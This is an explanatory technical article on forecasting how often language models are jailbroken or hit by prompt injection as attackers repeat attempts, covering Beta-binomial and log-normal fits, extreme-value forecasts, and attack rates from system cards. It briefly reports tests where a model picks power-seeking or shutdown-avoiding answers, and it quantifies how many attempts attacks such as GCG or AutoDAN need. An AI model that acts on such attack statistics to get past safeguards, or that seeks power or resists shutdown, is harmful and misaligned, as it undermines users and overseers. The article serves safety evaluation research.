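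Capping forecasts at 100% hides part of the error when true coverage is high. In this example, capping reduces the error at 1,000 attempts from 15 percentage points to 7.

The comparison doesn't seem to have included the 2024 formula, so the poor results for regression aren't evidence against it. The objections about correlated points, unequal variances and misleading terms at small k still apply to the formula and could matter a great deal with few attempts, but this test doesn't measure how much worse it would do than a Beta-binomial fit. The result for the binned fit is unaffected, because that method doesn't use the faulty regression. Schaeffer and colleagues' finding about the exponent also stands, because their baseline was the 2024 formula.

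A fair test would give both methods the same number of attempts at every problem and fit the line to log(−log(coverage)). The result could be close. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* uses the distribution of counts at 64 attempts per problem to calculate a Beta-binomial forecast of 91.3% for the same model at 1,000 attempts. That is further from the measured 93.3% than the line's forecast in the table. However, this comparison covers only one model, the line uses a measurement at 100 attempts, and both calculations leave out most of the sampling noise that a small budget would bring.

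### Extensions and error bounds in 2026

The Beta-binomial forecast assumes that attempts are independent, and the theory of ideal sampling doesn't cover this forecast. Kazdan and colleagues conjecture that adaptive sampling reduces its variance too, but leave the proof to future work. They also tried a version that adds a group of problems with zero probability of success, which would let a forecast level off below 100%.

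Several newer papers build on the Beta model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) treats α and β as functions of a model's loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts text and depends on its size and amount of training data. This makes it possible to forecast pass@k for combinations of size and training data that nobody has evaluated.

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) forecasts success under different token budgets, which limit how much a model can write in one attempt. It uses ten samples per problem at six budgets from 128 to 4,096 tokens. A separate model predicts the success rate. The Beta-binomial fit adjusts that prediction and estimates how much the true rates vary around it. Ignoring that variation would make the coverage forecast too high.

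*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) tests forecasts on code, using 16 models with five runs each. It predicts the share of problems that a model solves in all five runs. A Beta-binomial fit to two runs missed this share by 2.3 percentage points on average, and a fit to three runs missed it by 1.5. Raising the average pass rate to the fifth power, which ignores differences in difficulty, missed by about 34 points. The Beta model clearly helps here, but the share depends mainly on problems with p near 1. The result is therefore weak evidence about forecasts for 1,000 attempts, which depend on problems with p near zero.

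*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* examines how far data can narrow a forecast without assuming a Beta or any other family of distributions. It uses success rates measured from 10,000 attempts per problem to calculate the exact distribution of counts that an evaluation with fewer attempts would produce. It then finds the lowest and highest failure rates at 1,000 attempts that are compatible with those counts.

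| Model and benchmark | Measured failure rate at k = 1,000 | Possible range from 16 attempts | Possible range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, CodeContests | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

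For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, the results of 16 attempts per problem are compatible with anything from almost complete success to one problem in six unsolved. The ranges from 64 attempts assume that the evaluator knows the distribution of counts exactly, as if the benchmark had infinitely many problems, so they look more reassuring than they should. With a realistic number of problems, a deliberately crude 95% interval for the unsolved share runs from practically zero to 42% after 16 attempts.

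Fitting a Beta distribution gives a single forecast, but that forecast can be outside the range that the data allow. The paper fitted one to the counts expected from 64 attempts, after slightly smoothing the measured rates so that no problem had p exactly zero. On MATH, the forecast failure rate was too high for both the smaller Llama (8.7% instead of 6.6%) and the larger one (4.3% instead of 3.0%). It was also too high on CodeContests, at 72% instead of 68%. On GSM8K it was about 200 times too low, at 0.001% instead of 0.21%.

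The GSM8K failures nearly all come from one problem with p = 0.13%, while every other problem in the data has p above 20%. A Beta curve that fits the easy problems gives almost no probability to such an outlier. Yet the error in coverage is only 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for the smaller Llama on MATH. Kazdan and colleagues score forecasts by squared error in coverage, which would barely penalize the GSM8K forecast, even though that forecast would badly mislead someone who wanted to know how many problems remain unsolved.

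The paper recommends that evaluators report three results separately: coverage measured directly for k up to the number of attempts, the range of coverage consistent with the data for larger k, and any forecast that depends on an assumed distribution, along with its accuracy on held-out data.

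## Forecasting the success of repeated jailbreak attempts

A safety test that makes one attempt at each harmful request measures the risk from someone who gives up after one refusal. The risk from someone who keeps trying can be far higher. When Feng and colleagues ran one attack against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the difficulty distribution they fitted had an average success rate of 3.2% per attempt. Within 1,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded at least once on 88% of the requests.

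As with math problems, the left tail determines how fast the success rate climbs after the first few attempts. A first-attempt score is a poor guide to that tail because the easier requests dominate the average.

### From 100 attempts to 1,000

Feng and colleagues use the same Beta-binomial fit as Kazdan and colleagues to estimate how success rates vary across requests. The fitted α and β are specific to the attack, target model, judge and set of requests, so an evaluator has to fit them again if any of these changes.

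The two groups differ in how they get from the fit to a forecast. Kazdan and colleagues calculate it from both fitted parameters. Feng and colleagues' preferred method uses only α, which equals the exponent b, and starts from the success rate that the evaluator has already measured at n attempts. For large k, the failure rate is approximately a constant times k^(−α). Dividing the failure rate at k by the failure rate at n cancels the constant, which leaves

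forecast ASR@k = 1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/k)^α

Suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. After 1,000 attempts, the share of requests on which the attack still fails is 20% × (100/1,000)^0.4, or about 8%, so the forecast success rate is 92%. At 10,000 attempts, it is 96.8%.

This anchored formula takes the level from the data and only the slope from the fit. If the fitted distribution has the right exponent but the wrong share of requests with a near-zero chance of success per attempt, the error in that share doesn't carry over into the forecast.

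Feng and colleagues also compute a confidence interval by putting the upper and lower limits for α into the formula. If the standard error of α is 0.04, the 95% interval in the example runs from about 90.5% to 93.4%. This interval treats the starting rate of 80% as exact. If the evaluator tested 159 requests drawn from a larger population, that rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which adds about 1.3 points of error to the forecast for 1,000 attempts.

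### The test on 159 requests

To test the formula, Feng and colleagues ran three attacks against two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 159 requests from HarmBench. They scored every response with two automatic judges, which gave 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts at every request, so they could measure success at 1,000 attempts accurately. They then drew 100 attempts per request from this pool, used them to forecast success at 1,000, and repeated the procedure five times.

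A naive baseline uses each request's measured success rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^k, then averages the results. Over the 12 combinations, its mean error was 12.04 percentage points, compared with 1.66 for the anchored formula. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for the anchored formula, but the errors in its results table average 1.66.) The table in this section shows the six combinations scored by HarmBench's own classifier.

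| Attack | Target model | Measured ASR@1,000 | Naive forecast | Anchored forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| ADV-LLM | Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Text augmentation | GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Text augmentation | Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 99.97% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

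The naive forecast is too low because it assigns zero probability of success to every request that failed all 100 attempts. A request that succeeded even once has a measured rate of at least 1%, which gives a predicted chance of more than 99.99% that it succeeds at least once in 1,000 attempts. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is therefore almost the same as the share of requests that succeeded at least once in the first 100.

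In the earlier example of Beta(0.4, 4), 26.4% of requests have not succeeded after 100 attempts, so the naive forecast stays near 73.6% for any larger k. But about 60% of the remaining requests would succeed during the next 900 attempts, so the true success rate at k = 1,000 is 89.4%. The anchored formula gives 89.5%.

This baseline is easy to beat. Feng and colleagues tested a harder one, the straight line that Hughes and colleagues fitted to −log(ASR@k) in 2024, as a variant of their own method. They report that the anchored formula was more accurate in both settings they tried, from 100 attempts to 500 and from 200 to 1,000. Kazdan and colleagues' experiments lacked this comparison because their regression used a different formula, but Feng and colleagues' test covers only a fivefold extrapolation.

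The anchored forecast still underestimated attack success, the more dangerous kind of error, for nine of the 12 combinations and overestimated it for two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the tendency to underestimate and leave its cause to future work. The errors look larger relative to the share of requests that a model still withstands. For Jailbreak-R1 against Llama-3.1-8B, the forecast was that 3.6% of requests would remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts, but only 1.3% did.

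The Beta assumption passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, Feng and colleagues found borderline results or too many requests with success rates near 0 or 1. The largest forecast error, 6 points, came from one of these three. Passing the test shows that a Beta distribution describes the observed counts reasonably well, but not that it has the right shape near zero, which a later 2026 paper disputes. Feng and colleagues also derive a version of their formula that includes a group of unbreakable requests and therefore levels off below 100%, but the forecasts in their main test don't include such a group.

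### How much testing a forecast needs

Making 100 attempts at each of 159 requests takes 15,900 in total, a tenth of what it would take to measure success at 1,000 attempts per request directly. Forecasts from fewer attempts are somewhat less accurate. The average error in the forecast for 1,000 attempts was 2.3 points when using 50 attempts per request and 1.3 points when using 200.

Feng and colleagues also forecast results for all 159 requests using data from only some of them. The average error rose from 1.7 points with data from all the requests to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. This check is useful because, in the main test, the forecasts cover the same requests that supplied the data.

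With a fixed total, the division between requests and attempts made little difference. Using about 8,000 attempts in all, the average error was 2.3 points for 40 requests with 200 attempts each and 2.2 for 159 requests with 50 each. Using about 800, it was between 3.0 and 3.5 points, and 80 requests with 10 attempts each did best. (The paper labels these totals as 80,000 and 8,000, ten times the products of its own columns.)

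A company estimating risk from real traffic would have more attempts for some requests than for others. To imitate this, Feng and colleagues drew the number of attempts for each request at random, from 1 up to twice the average. Errors rose for every method. With an average of 50 attempts and a target of 200, forecasting from both Beta parameters beat the anchored formula by 0.8 points, probably because there was no longer a clean measurement at a single n for the anchored formula to start from.

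### The attack that starts behind can win

Ranking attacks by their success rate on one attempt may give the wrong order for an attacker who makes many attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's classifier as judge, ADV-LLM had a higher success rate than text augmentation at one attempt. Text augmentation had overtaken it by the 15th attempt, and at 1,000 attempts its success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

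The reversal comes from the fitted parameters, which are α = 0.16 and β = 0.44 for ADV-LLM, and α = 0.37 and β = 2.14 for text augmentation. The table gives the success rates calculated from them.

| Attempts k | ADV-LLM | Text augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7% | 14.7% |
| 10 | 48.8% | 49.7% |
| 100 | 64.6% | 77.3% |
| 1,000 | 75.5% | 90.3% |

The calculated curves cross at about nine attempts, slightly earlier than the measured ones. Under the fitted distributions, ADV-LLM succeeds more than 90% of the time on about a tenth of the requests, while text augmentation does so on about 0.2% of them, so ADV-LLM leads at first. But ADV-LLM has a success rate below one in 1,000 on 26% of requests, compared with 11% for text augmentation, which puts text augmentation ahead at large k.

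The same can happen when an evaluator compares two models, or one model with and without a safeguard. A change that makes a model refuse more often on requests it sometimes answers will improve the first-attempt score. But it may do little against an attacker with thousands of attempts unless it also lowers the attacker's success rate on requests the model nearly always refuses.

### How many attempts reach 95%

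The anchored formula also works in reverse. For a target success rate τ, solving it for k gives

attempts needed = n·((1 − ASR@n)/(1 − τ))^(1/α)

In the earlier example, with 80% success at 100 attempts and α = 0.4, reaching 95% means cutting the unbroken share from 20% to 5%, a factor of 4. That takes 100 × 4^2.5, or 3,200 attempts. Feng and colleagues suggest reporting the required number of attempts as a measure of robustness, because developers can use it to judge how much effort an attacker would need.

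They tested it on three combinations, using 200 attempts per request to predict when success would reach 95%.

| Attack and target model | Attempts measured | Attempts predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Text augmentation, Llama-3.1-8B | 484 | 466 |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama-3.1-8B | 320 | 382 |
| Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1-mini | 223 | 197 |

These are short extrapolations. In the third case, the prediction of 197 attempts is below the 200 already made, so the sampled data had reached the target and no extrapolation was needed.

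Longer forecasts of the number of attempts needed to reach a target success rate are much more sensitive to errors in α than forecasts of the success rate itself, because the number of attempts depends on an exponent of 1/α. If the true α in the example is 0.36 instead of 0.4, the success rate at 1,000 attempts falls only from 92.0% to 91.3%, but the number of attempts needed for a 95% success rate rises from 3,200 to about 4,700.

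In Feng and colleagues' formula, a small α means that risk grows slowly with more attempts. Starting from 80% at 100 attempts, an attacker needs about 570 attempts to reach 95% if α is 0.8, and about 102,000 if α is 0.2. Growth is slow because a small α means that many requests have success rates close to zero, and these take a very large number of attempts to succeed. Feng and colleagues misread the formula when they write that a small α means that risk grows rapidly, so that an attacker needs surprisingly few attempts to reach a high success rate.

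The paper's own data show the same thing. If the fitted exponents continued to hold beyond 1,000 attempts, text augmentation would reach 95% success against GPT-4.1-mini after about 2,900 attempts. ADV-LLM, with less than half the exponent, would need about 22 million. That figure is extrapolated far beyond any measurement and is useful only for showing the direction of the effect. A developer who followed the paper's remark would wrongly worry more about ADV-LLM than about text augmentation.

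### Many different requests instead of many attempts at one

So far, the attacker has repeated one particular request. A company that serves millions of users also faces the risk that at least one of a very large number of different queries gets past the model's safeguards.

The hardest requests, in the left tail of the success-rate distribution, hardly affect the risk that an attacker succeeds on at least one of many different requests. If success rates follow Beta(0.4, 4), an attacker who makes 100 attempts at one randomly chosen request has a 73.6% chance of success. Trying 100 different requests once each raises the chance of at least one success to 99.99%, because the attacker doesn't need the hardest ones to work. Feng and colleagues also derive this second case, where the chance that every request fails falls exponentially with the number of requests, at a rate that depends only on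 the average success rate.

Forecasting is difficult when the average success rate is tiny and a few unusual queries account for most of it, because a small test will probably not include them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this by extrapolating from the *right* tail, the queries with the highest success rates. They estimate a success rate for each of 100 to 1,000 test queries, then forecast the highest rate among tens of thousands of queries.

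Their method converts each success rate p into a score, s = −log(−log p), which rises with p. It then uses a result from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a high score is approximately a straight-line function of the score. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the score that only one query in n should exceed:

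log(1/n) = a·s + b, so s = −(log n + b)/a

Here a is negative. (The paper prints log n − b in the second equation, which is a sign error.) If Q(n) is the success rate corresponding to that score, converting back gives

−log Q(n) = e^(b/a)·n^(1/a)

This is a power law in n with the same form as the 2024 formula for −log(coverage), but it describes the success rate of an extreme query, whereas the 2024 formula describes an average over a whole benchmark.

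For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have success rates above 0.01% and the top 0.1% have rates above 0.1%. The corresponding values of −log p are 9.21 and 6.91, so a tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.89, a success rate of 2%. Among 100,000 queries, the one most likely to succeed is therefore forecast to do so about one time in 50, although at most a handful of the test queries succeeded more than one time in 1,000.

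### How accurate the extreme-value forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on machine-written queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model's token probabilities rather than sampling responses. This takes much less computation and can measure extremely small probabilities. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is equivalent to assuming that −log p is log-normal.

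They forecast three quantities:

| Quantity | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest success rate among n queries | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen success rate | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance that at least one of n queries succeeds, one attempt each (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. That is very large by the standards of Feng and colleagues, but the two sets of errors aren't comparable, because Jones and colleagues were often forecasting extremely small probabilities. Their forecasts of the highest success rate were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000.

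The forecasts of the highest rate were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues say that an unbiased method would be too low half the time. But their method forecasts the rate that one query in n exceeds, and even a perfect forecast of that threshold would be below the highest rate among n queries 63% of the time. Their forecasts are therefore biased upward by more than the comparison with 50% suggests. In a safety test, it is better to overestimate the highest rate than to underestimate it.

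A smaller experiment, closer to ordinary use, sampled 100 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 where successes were very rare, and checked each response for useful content. Forecasts of the highest success rate were off by an average of 17 percentage points. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

The method also applies to behavior that nobody is trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, standing instructions that developers give a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no prompt in the test set had made the model choose the bad answer more than half the time, the forecast maximum was off by an average of 14 points, compared with 18 for the log-normal method.

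Fitting a line to only ten queries makes the forecast sensitive to which ones happen to be in the test. The forecast also depends on later queries coming from the same distribution as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues note that real attackers may adapt. The researchers checked extrapolations of up to about three orders of magnitude, well short of the billions of queries that a popular service handles.

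An evaluator needs both tails to make both kinds of forecast. Feng and colleagues' formula can show that a model will withstand a tenth of all requests even after 1,000 attempts at each, but that isn't enough if a single harmful answer would be a disaster. Jones and colleagues' method can predict that one query in 100,000 will succeed, but it doesn't estimate how many of the others would eventually succeed with repeated attempts.

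### Attack rates in developers' system cards

Some developers now publish attack success rates after different numbers of attempts in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's safety tests. Most of the published figures below are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads while doing a task for someone else. The same statistics apply as for jailbreaks, with test scenarios in place of harmful requests.

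In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported attack success rates of 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10 and 63% after 100 on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Anthropic also reported results after 1 and 200 attempts by an automated attacker. VentureBeat gives similar figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

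In July 2026, Anthropic reported the share of all attempts that succeeded against Claude Opus 5 and the number of scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts. It also tested several companies' models on a newer Gray Swan benchmark, with up to 15 attempts. The last column of the table shows what the success rate would be if every scenario were equally hard and attempts were independent.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Success within k attempts | If all scenarios were equal |
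|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, first Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% (k = 100) | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, standard thinking | 0.7% | 17.5% (k = 200) | 75% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, extended thinking | 17.8% | 78.6% (k = 200) | practically 100% |
| Opus 5, coding, with thinking | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios (k = 200) | 67% |
| Opus 5, computer use, with thinking | 0.54% | 1 of 14 scenarios (k = 200) | 66% |
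| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% (k = 15) | 3% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% (k = 15) | 38% |

In every row, successes appear to cluster in some scenarios, although similarity among attempts could also produce part of the gap. The two rows for Opus 5 with 200 attempts show how much the second figure adds. About one attempt in 180 succeeded in each test, but the successes came from a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the computer-use scenarios. The two would look equally risky from the per-attempt rate alone.

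Two settings can also rank differently by per-attempt success rate than by the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds. In the computer-use test without extra safeguards, attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 7.14% of attempts with extended thinking and 6.21% without it. Yet the attacker succeeded in 7 of the 14 scenarios with thinking and in 9 without. The difference of two scenarios could easily be chance, so these results don't show which setting is safer, but they do show that the per-attempt rate isn't enough to decide.

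Forecasting beyond the published k is much riskier. A Beta distribution that matches the first two figures for Opus 4.5 (4.7% at one attempt and 33.6% at ten) gives about 85% at 100 attempts, but the reported rate was 63%. Two points at small k constrain the left tail only weakly, even when they determine both parameters of the assumed distribution.

As with unsolved math problems, a scenario with no success in 200 attempts may be either very hard or impossible to break. If the 13 unbroken computer-use scenarios for Opus 5 all had a success rate of 0.1%, there would be a 7% chance of no success in 200 attempts at each. At that rate, attackers would break 86% of them within 2,000 attempts at each.

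Feng and colleagues' formula requires attempts to be independent draws with a fixed success rate. Anthropic's automated attacker improves with experience, so its 200 attempts at a scenario may not meet that requirement. Anthropic calls its threat model deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually don't know the exact setup they are attacking and risk detection when they retry. On the other hand, Gray Swan's benchmarks consist of known attacks, and a new attack may succeed more often. The tests also change between cards, so a lower attack success rate for a newer model is evidence of progress only when Anthropic ran both models on the same version of the test.

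Which column matters more depends on the attacker. Someone trying to compromise one target can keep trying, so the success rate within many attempts describes that risk. Someone who puts a malicious instruction on a public web page may reach thousands of different agents once each, so the average success rate per attempt is the better guide, provided that the tested scenarios represent the agents that read the page.

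## Whether the power law holds at larger numbers of attempts

Most of the forecasts so far assume that the exponent stays fixed, however large k becomes. Two papers dispute this for jailbreaks. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, March 2026) reported that the power law becomes an exponential when an attack is strong relative to the model's safety training. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) argued that the curve was never a power law and that the exponential comes from testing a limited number of requests.

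### Every finite benchmark ends in an exponential

For a benchmark of M problems,

failure rate at k = [(1 − p_1)^k + … + (1 − p_M)^k] / M

If every problem has a per-attempt success probability p above zero, the hardest problem accounts for nearly all the remaining failure once the number of attempts k is well past 1/p for that problem. The failure rate across all problems then falls exponentially, as it does for the hardest problem alone.

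Suppose a benchmark has eight problems with p = 0.1, four with p = 0.01, two with p = 0.001 and one with p = 0.0001. A larger benchmark has twice as many problems at each of these levels, plus one with p = 0.00001.

| Attempts k | Failure rate, 15 problems | Failure rate, 31 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.6% | 63.8% |
| 100 | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| 1,000 | 10.9% | 13.8% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.0003% | 1.2% |
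| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 0.00015% |

Up to 1,000 attempts, both curves look roughly like power laws. The smaller benchmark's failure rate then falls by a factor of 4.5 between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, and by a further factor of about 8,000 between 10,000 and 100,000. In the larger benchmark, the same steep drop happens at ten times as many attempts, because the model is a tenth as likely to solve its hardest problem on each attempt.

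The change shows in the local exponent, which is minus the slope of the log-log plot at a given k. A power law has a constant local exponent. When one problem with success rate p accounts for all the remaining failure, the local exponent is about kp, so it rises from 1 at k = 1/p to 10 at k = 10/p.

This happened early in the GSM8K results for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, where one problem with p = 0.13% causes nearly all the failures. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* gives a failure rate of 0.80% at 16 attempts. The rate is 0.69% at 100 attempts and 0.21% at 1,000. The local exponent rises from about 0.13 at 100 attempts to 1.3 at 1,000, so this curve never follows a power law.

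### An exponential term under strong attacks

Halder and colleagues allow for a lowest success rate that no request falls below, however many requests there are. Let s = 1 − p be the chance that one answer to a request is safe, and let the highest possible value of s be e^(−μ). The average failure rate of the attack is then

E[s^k] = e^(−μk) · E[(s/e^(−μ))^k]

The second factor is an average of the kind that produces a power law, because s/e^(−μ) can come arbitrarily close to 1. If the share of requests within a small relative distance ε of the highest value is c·ε^ν, the result for large k is

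failure rate ≈ c · Γ(ν + 1) · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk)

When μ = 0, some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, and the formula is the usual power law with exponent ν. If the lowest success rate is 0.1%, μ is about 0.001, and the exponential factor is 0.90 at 100 attempts, 0.37 at 1,000 and 0.00005 at 10,000. In one of their 2025 examples, Schaeffer and colleagues use a density proportional to 1/p that starts above p = 0, which gives the same mixture with ν = 1.

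Halder and colleagues measured the attack success rate of instruction-tuned Llama and OLMo models, with Mistral-7B as the judge. They compared plain harmful requests with requests that included adversarial text added by one of two automated methods, GCG or AutoDAN. Plain requests gave a curve close to a power law, while the added text made failures disappear much faster. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports similar trends for models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and for two sets of requests, AdvBench and HarmBench.

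They attribute the crossover to the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training. Under attack, the curve for a model they label GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to a straight line on the log-log plot, while the curve for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct bent strongly downward. They also plotted how safe each AdvBench request was for the Llama model with and without GCG, and the text GCG added shifted the safe end of the distribution.

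Their explanation uses a simplified model based on spin glasses, which are magnets with disordered interactions. In the model, likely answers form clusters, some of them unsafe, and the added text acts like a magnetic field that pulls answers toward the unsafe clusters. When the field is weak, some requests almost never get an unsafe answer, which gives a power law. When it is strong, every request has at least some minimum chance of getting one, which gives an exponential.

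This evidence is inconclusive because any finite set of breakable requests has a lowest success rate, so a fit to enough attempts will give a positive μ even if harder requests exist outside the set. Comparing the two models doesn't resolve this. A weaker model's hardest request is usually easier to break, so its curve should bend earlier under either explanation. A better test would vary the number of requests, but Halder and colleagues' June summary of the work for Harvard's Kempner Institute doesn't describe such a test.

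### Why log-normal difficulty makes the exponent rise

Biroli starts from a different distribution of difficulty. A request's barrier is −log p, where log is the natural logarithm. Each tenfold drop in p adds 2.3 to the barrier, so it is 4.6 at p = 1% and 6.9 at p = 0.1%.

After k attempts, the unbroken requests are mostly those with barriers above log k. Ten times as many attempts raise that threshold by 2.3. A power law requires each such step to eliminate the same fraction of the remaining requests. If barriers instead follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the tail thins out faster and faster, and each step eliminates a larger fraction than the one before. For large k, the local exponent is roughly

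(log k − m) / s²

where m is the mean barrier and s is its standard deviation. The exponent therefore grows with log k and never levels off. It grows more slowly when requests differ more in difficulty, because s² is larger.

A variable whose logarithm is normal has a log-normal distribution, so this is a log-normal distribution of success rates. Biroli derives it from a physical analogy in which producing an unsafe answer means crossing a barrier:

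p = e^(−α − η/T)

Here α is a fixed barrier for each request, η is an additional barrier that depends on the attacker's random alterations to the prompt, and T is the sampling temperature. Biroli assumes that α is normally distributed across requests and that η follows an exponential distribution whose rate is log-normal across requests. Averaging p over the alterations gives each request a total barrier, and these totals are approximately normally distributed across requests. The bell curve is thus largely an assumption, although the barriers Biroli estimated for individual requests were consistent with it.

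### Why Beta and log-normal agree at small k

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models Biroli tested, the fitted barriers have a mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76. The table compares the failure rates that this log-normal distribution implies with those of a Beta(0.45, 12.4) distribution, chosen to match it at 10 and 100 attempts.

| Attempts k | Log-normal | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.9% | 96.5% |
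| 10 | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| 30 | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| 100 | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| 1,000 | 7.2% | 13.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.43% | 4.9% |

Up to 100 attempts, the curves stay within about two percentage points of each other. With 400 requests, the standard error of the failure rate at 30 attempts is 2.4 points, so the average curve is not enough to distinguish the distributions. By 10,000 attempts, the Beta failure rate is more than 11 times the log-normal one.

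The two distributions give similar results at first because a request with p = 0.1% and one with p = 0.001% will both probably remain unbroken after 100 attempts. The distributions can therefore contain similar numbers of such requests but differ in how hard those requests are, and the difference shows only when k is large enough for some of them to break.

A rising exponent at small k is also consistent with a Beta distribution. For the Beta distribution in the table, the local exponent rises from 0.32 at 30 attempts to 0.40 at 100 before leveling off at 0.45, whereas the log-normal exponent keeps rising.

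*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* gives an exact example of the same ambiguity. If success rates are spread uniformly from 0 to 1, the failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), a power law for large k. A weighted set of just 33 success rates gives exactly the same distribution of success counts in 64 attempts as the uniform spread. The lowest success rate in that set is about 0.13%, so its failure rate eventually falls exponentially. At 10,000 attempts, the failure rate is 0.01% for the uniform spread and practically zero for the set of 33.

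### The exponent measured up to 10,000 attempts

Biroli made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 AdvBench requests on two open models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each attempt added fresh random noise to the numbers that represent the request inside the model, so the attack needs access to the model itself. An automatic judge, Granite Guardian, labeled the answers. Biroli repeated the analysis with HarmBench's stricter classifier, and again counting an attempt as a success only if both judges did.

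On the 3-billion-parameter model, the local exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, without leveling off. The exponents fitted to the 2024 data are all below 1. But part of the rise occurs because the set of requests is finite. The hardest request had a success rate of about 0.9%, so the exponential regime begins at around 111 attempts. By 10,000 attempts, the local exponent was about 100, close to the value of kp for that request.

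The 7-billion-parameter model gives cleaner evidence because no single request accounts for more than half of its failure rate until k exceeds 5,000. The table shows the model's local exponents.

| Attempts k | Measured, Granite labels | Measured, HarmBench labels | Log-normal fit, HarmBench labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
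| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

With either judge, the exponent keeps rising across two orders of magnitude. It would have stayed near 0.45 under the Beta distribution that matched the log-normal one at 10 and 100 attempts.

The log-normal distribution fits the HarmBench values closely but seems to fit Granite less well. Putting the fitted mean and standard deviation into Biroli's formula gives an exponent of about 1.2 at 3,000 attempts, compared with the measured 0.89. The fitted failure rate there is only about 2%, or nine of the 400 requests, so the gap could be due to chance. The data therefore support a rising exponent more strongly than they support the exact rise that a log-normal distribution predicts.

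### Predicting success at 10,000 attempts

Biroli also fitted the log-normal law, the Beta law of Feng and colleagues, and a plain power law to data from up to 100 prompt variants per request. Biroli then compared their forecasts with the separate runs of up to 10,000 attempts. The error in the table is the average absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and measured failure rates, so an error of 0.30 means a typical forecast was off by a factor of two.

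| Model and labels | Log-normal | Beta | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, Granite | 0.09 | 0.22 | 1.30 |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 3B, both judges agree | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 7B, Granite | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 7B, HarmBench | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 7B, both judges agree | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

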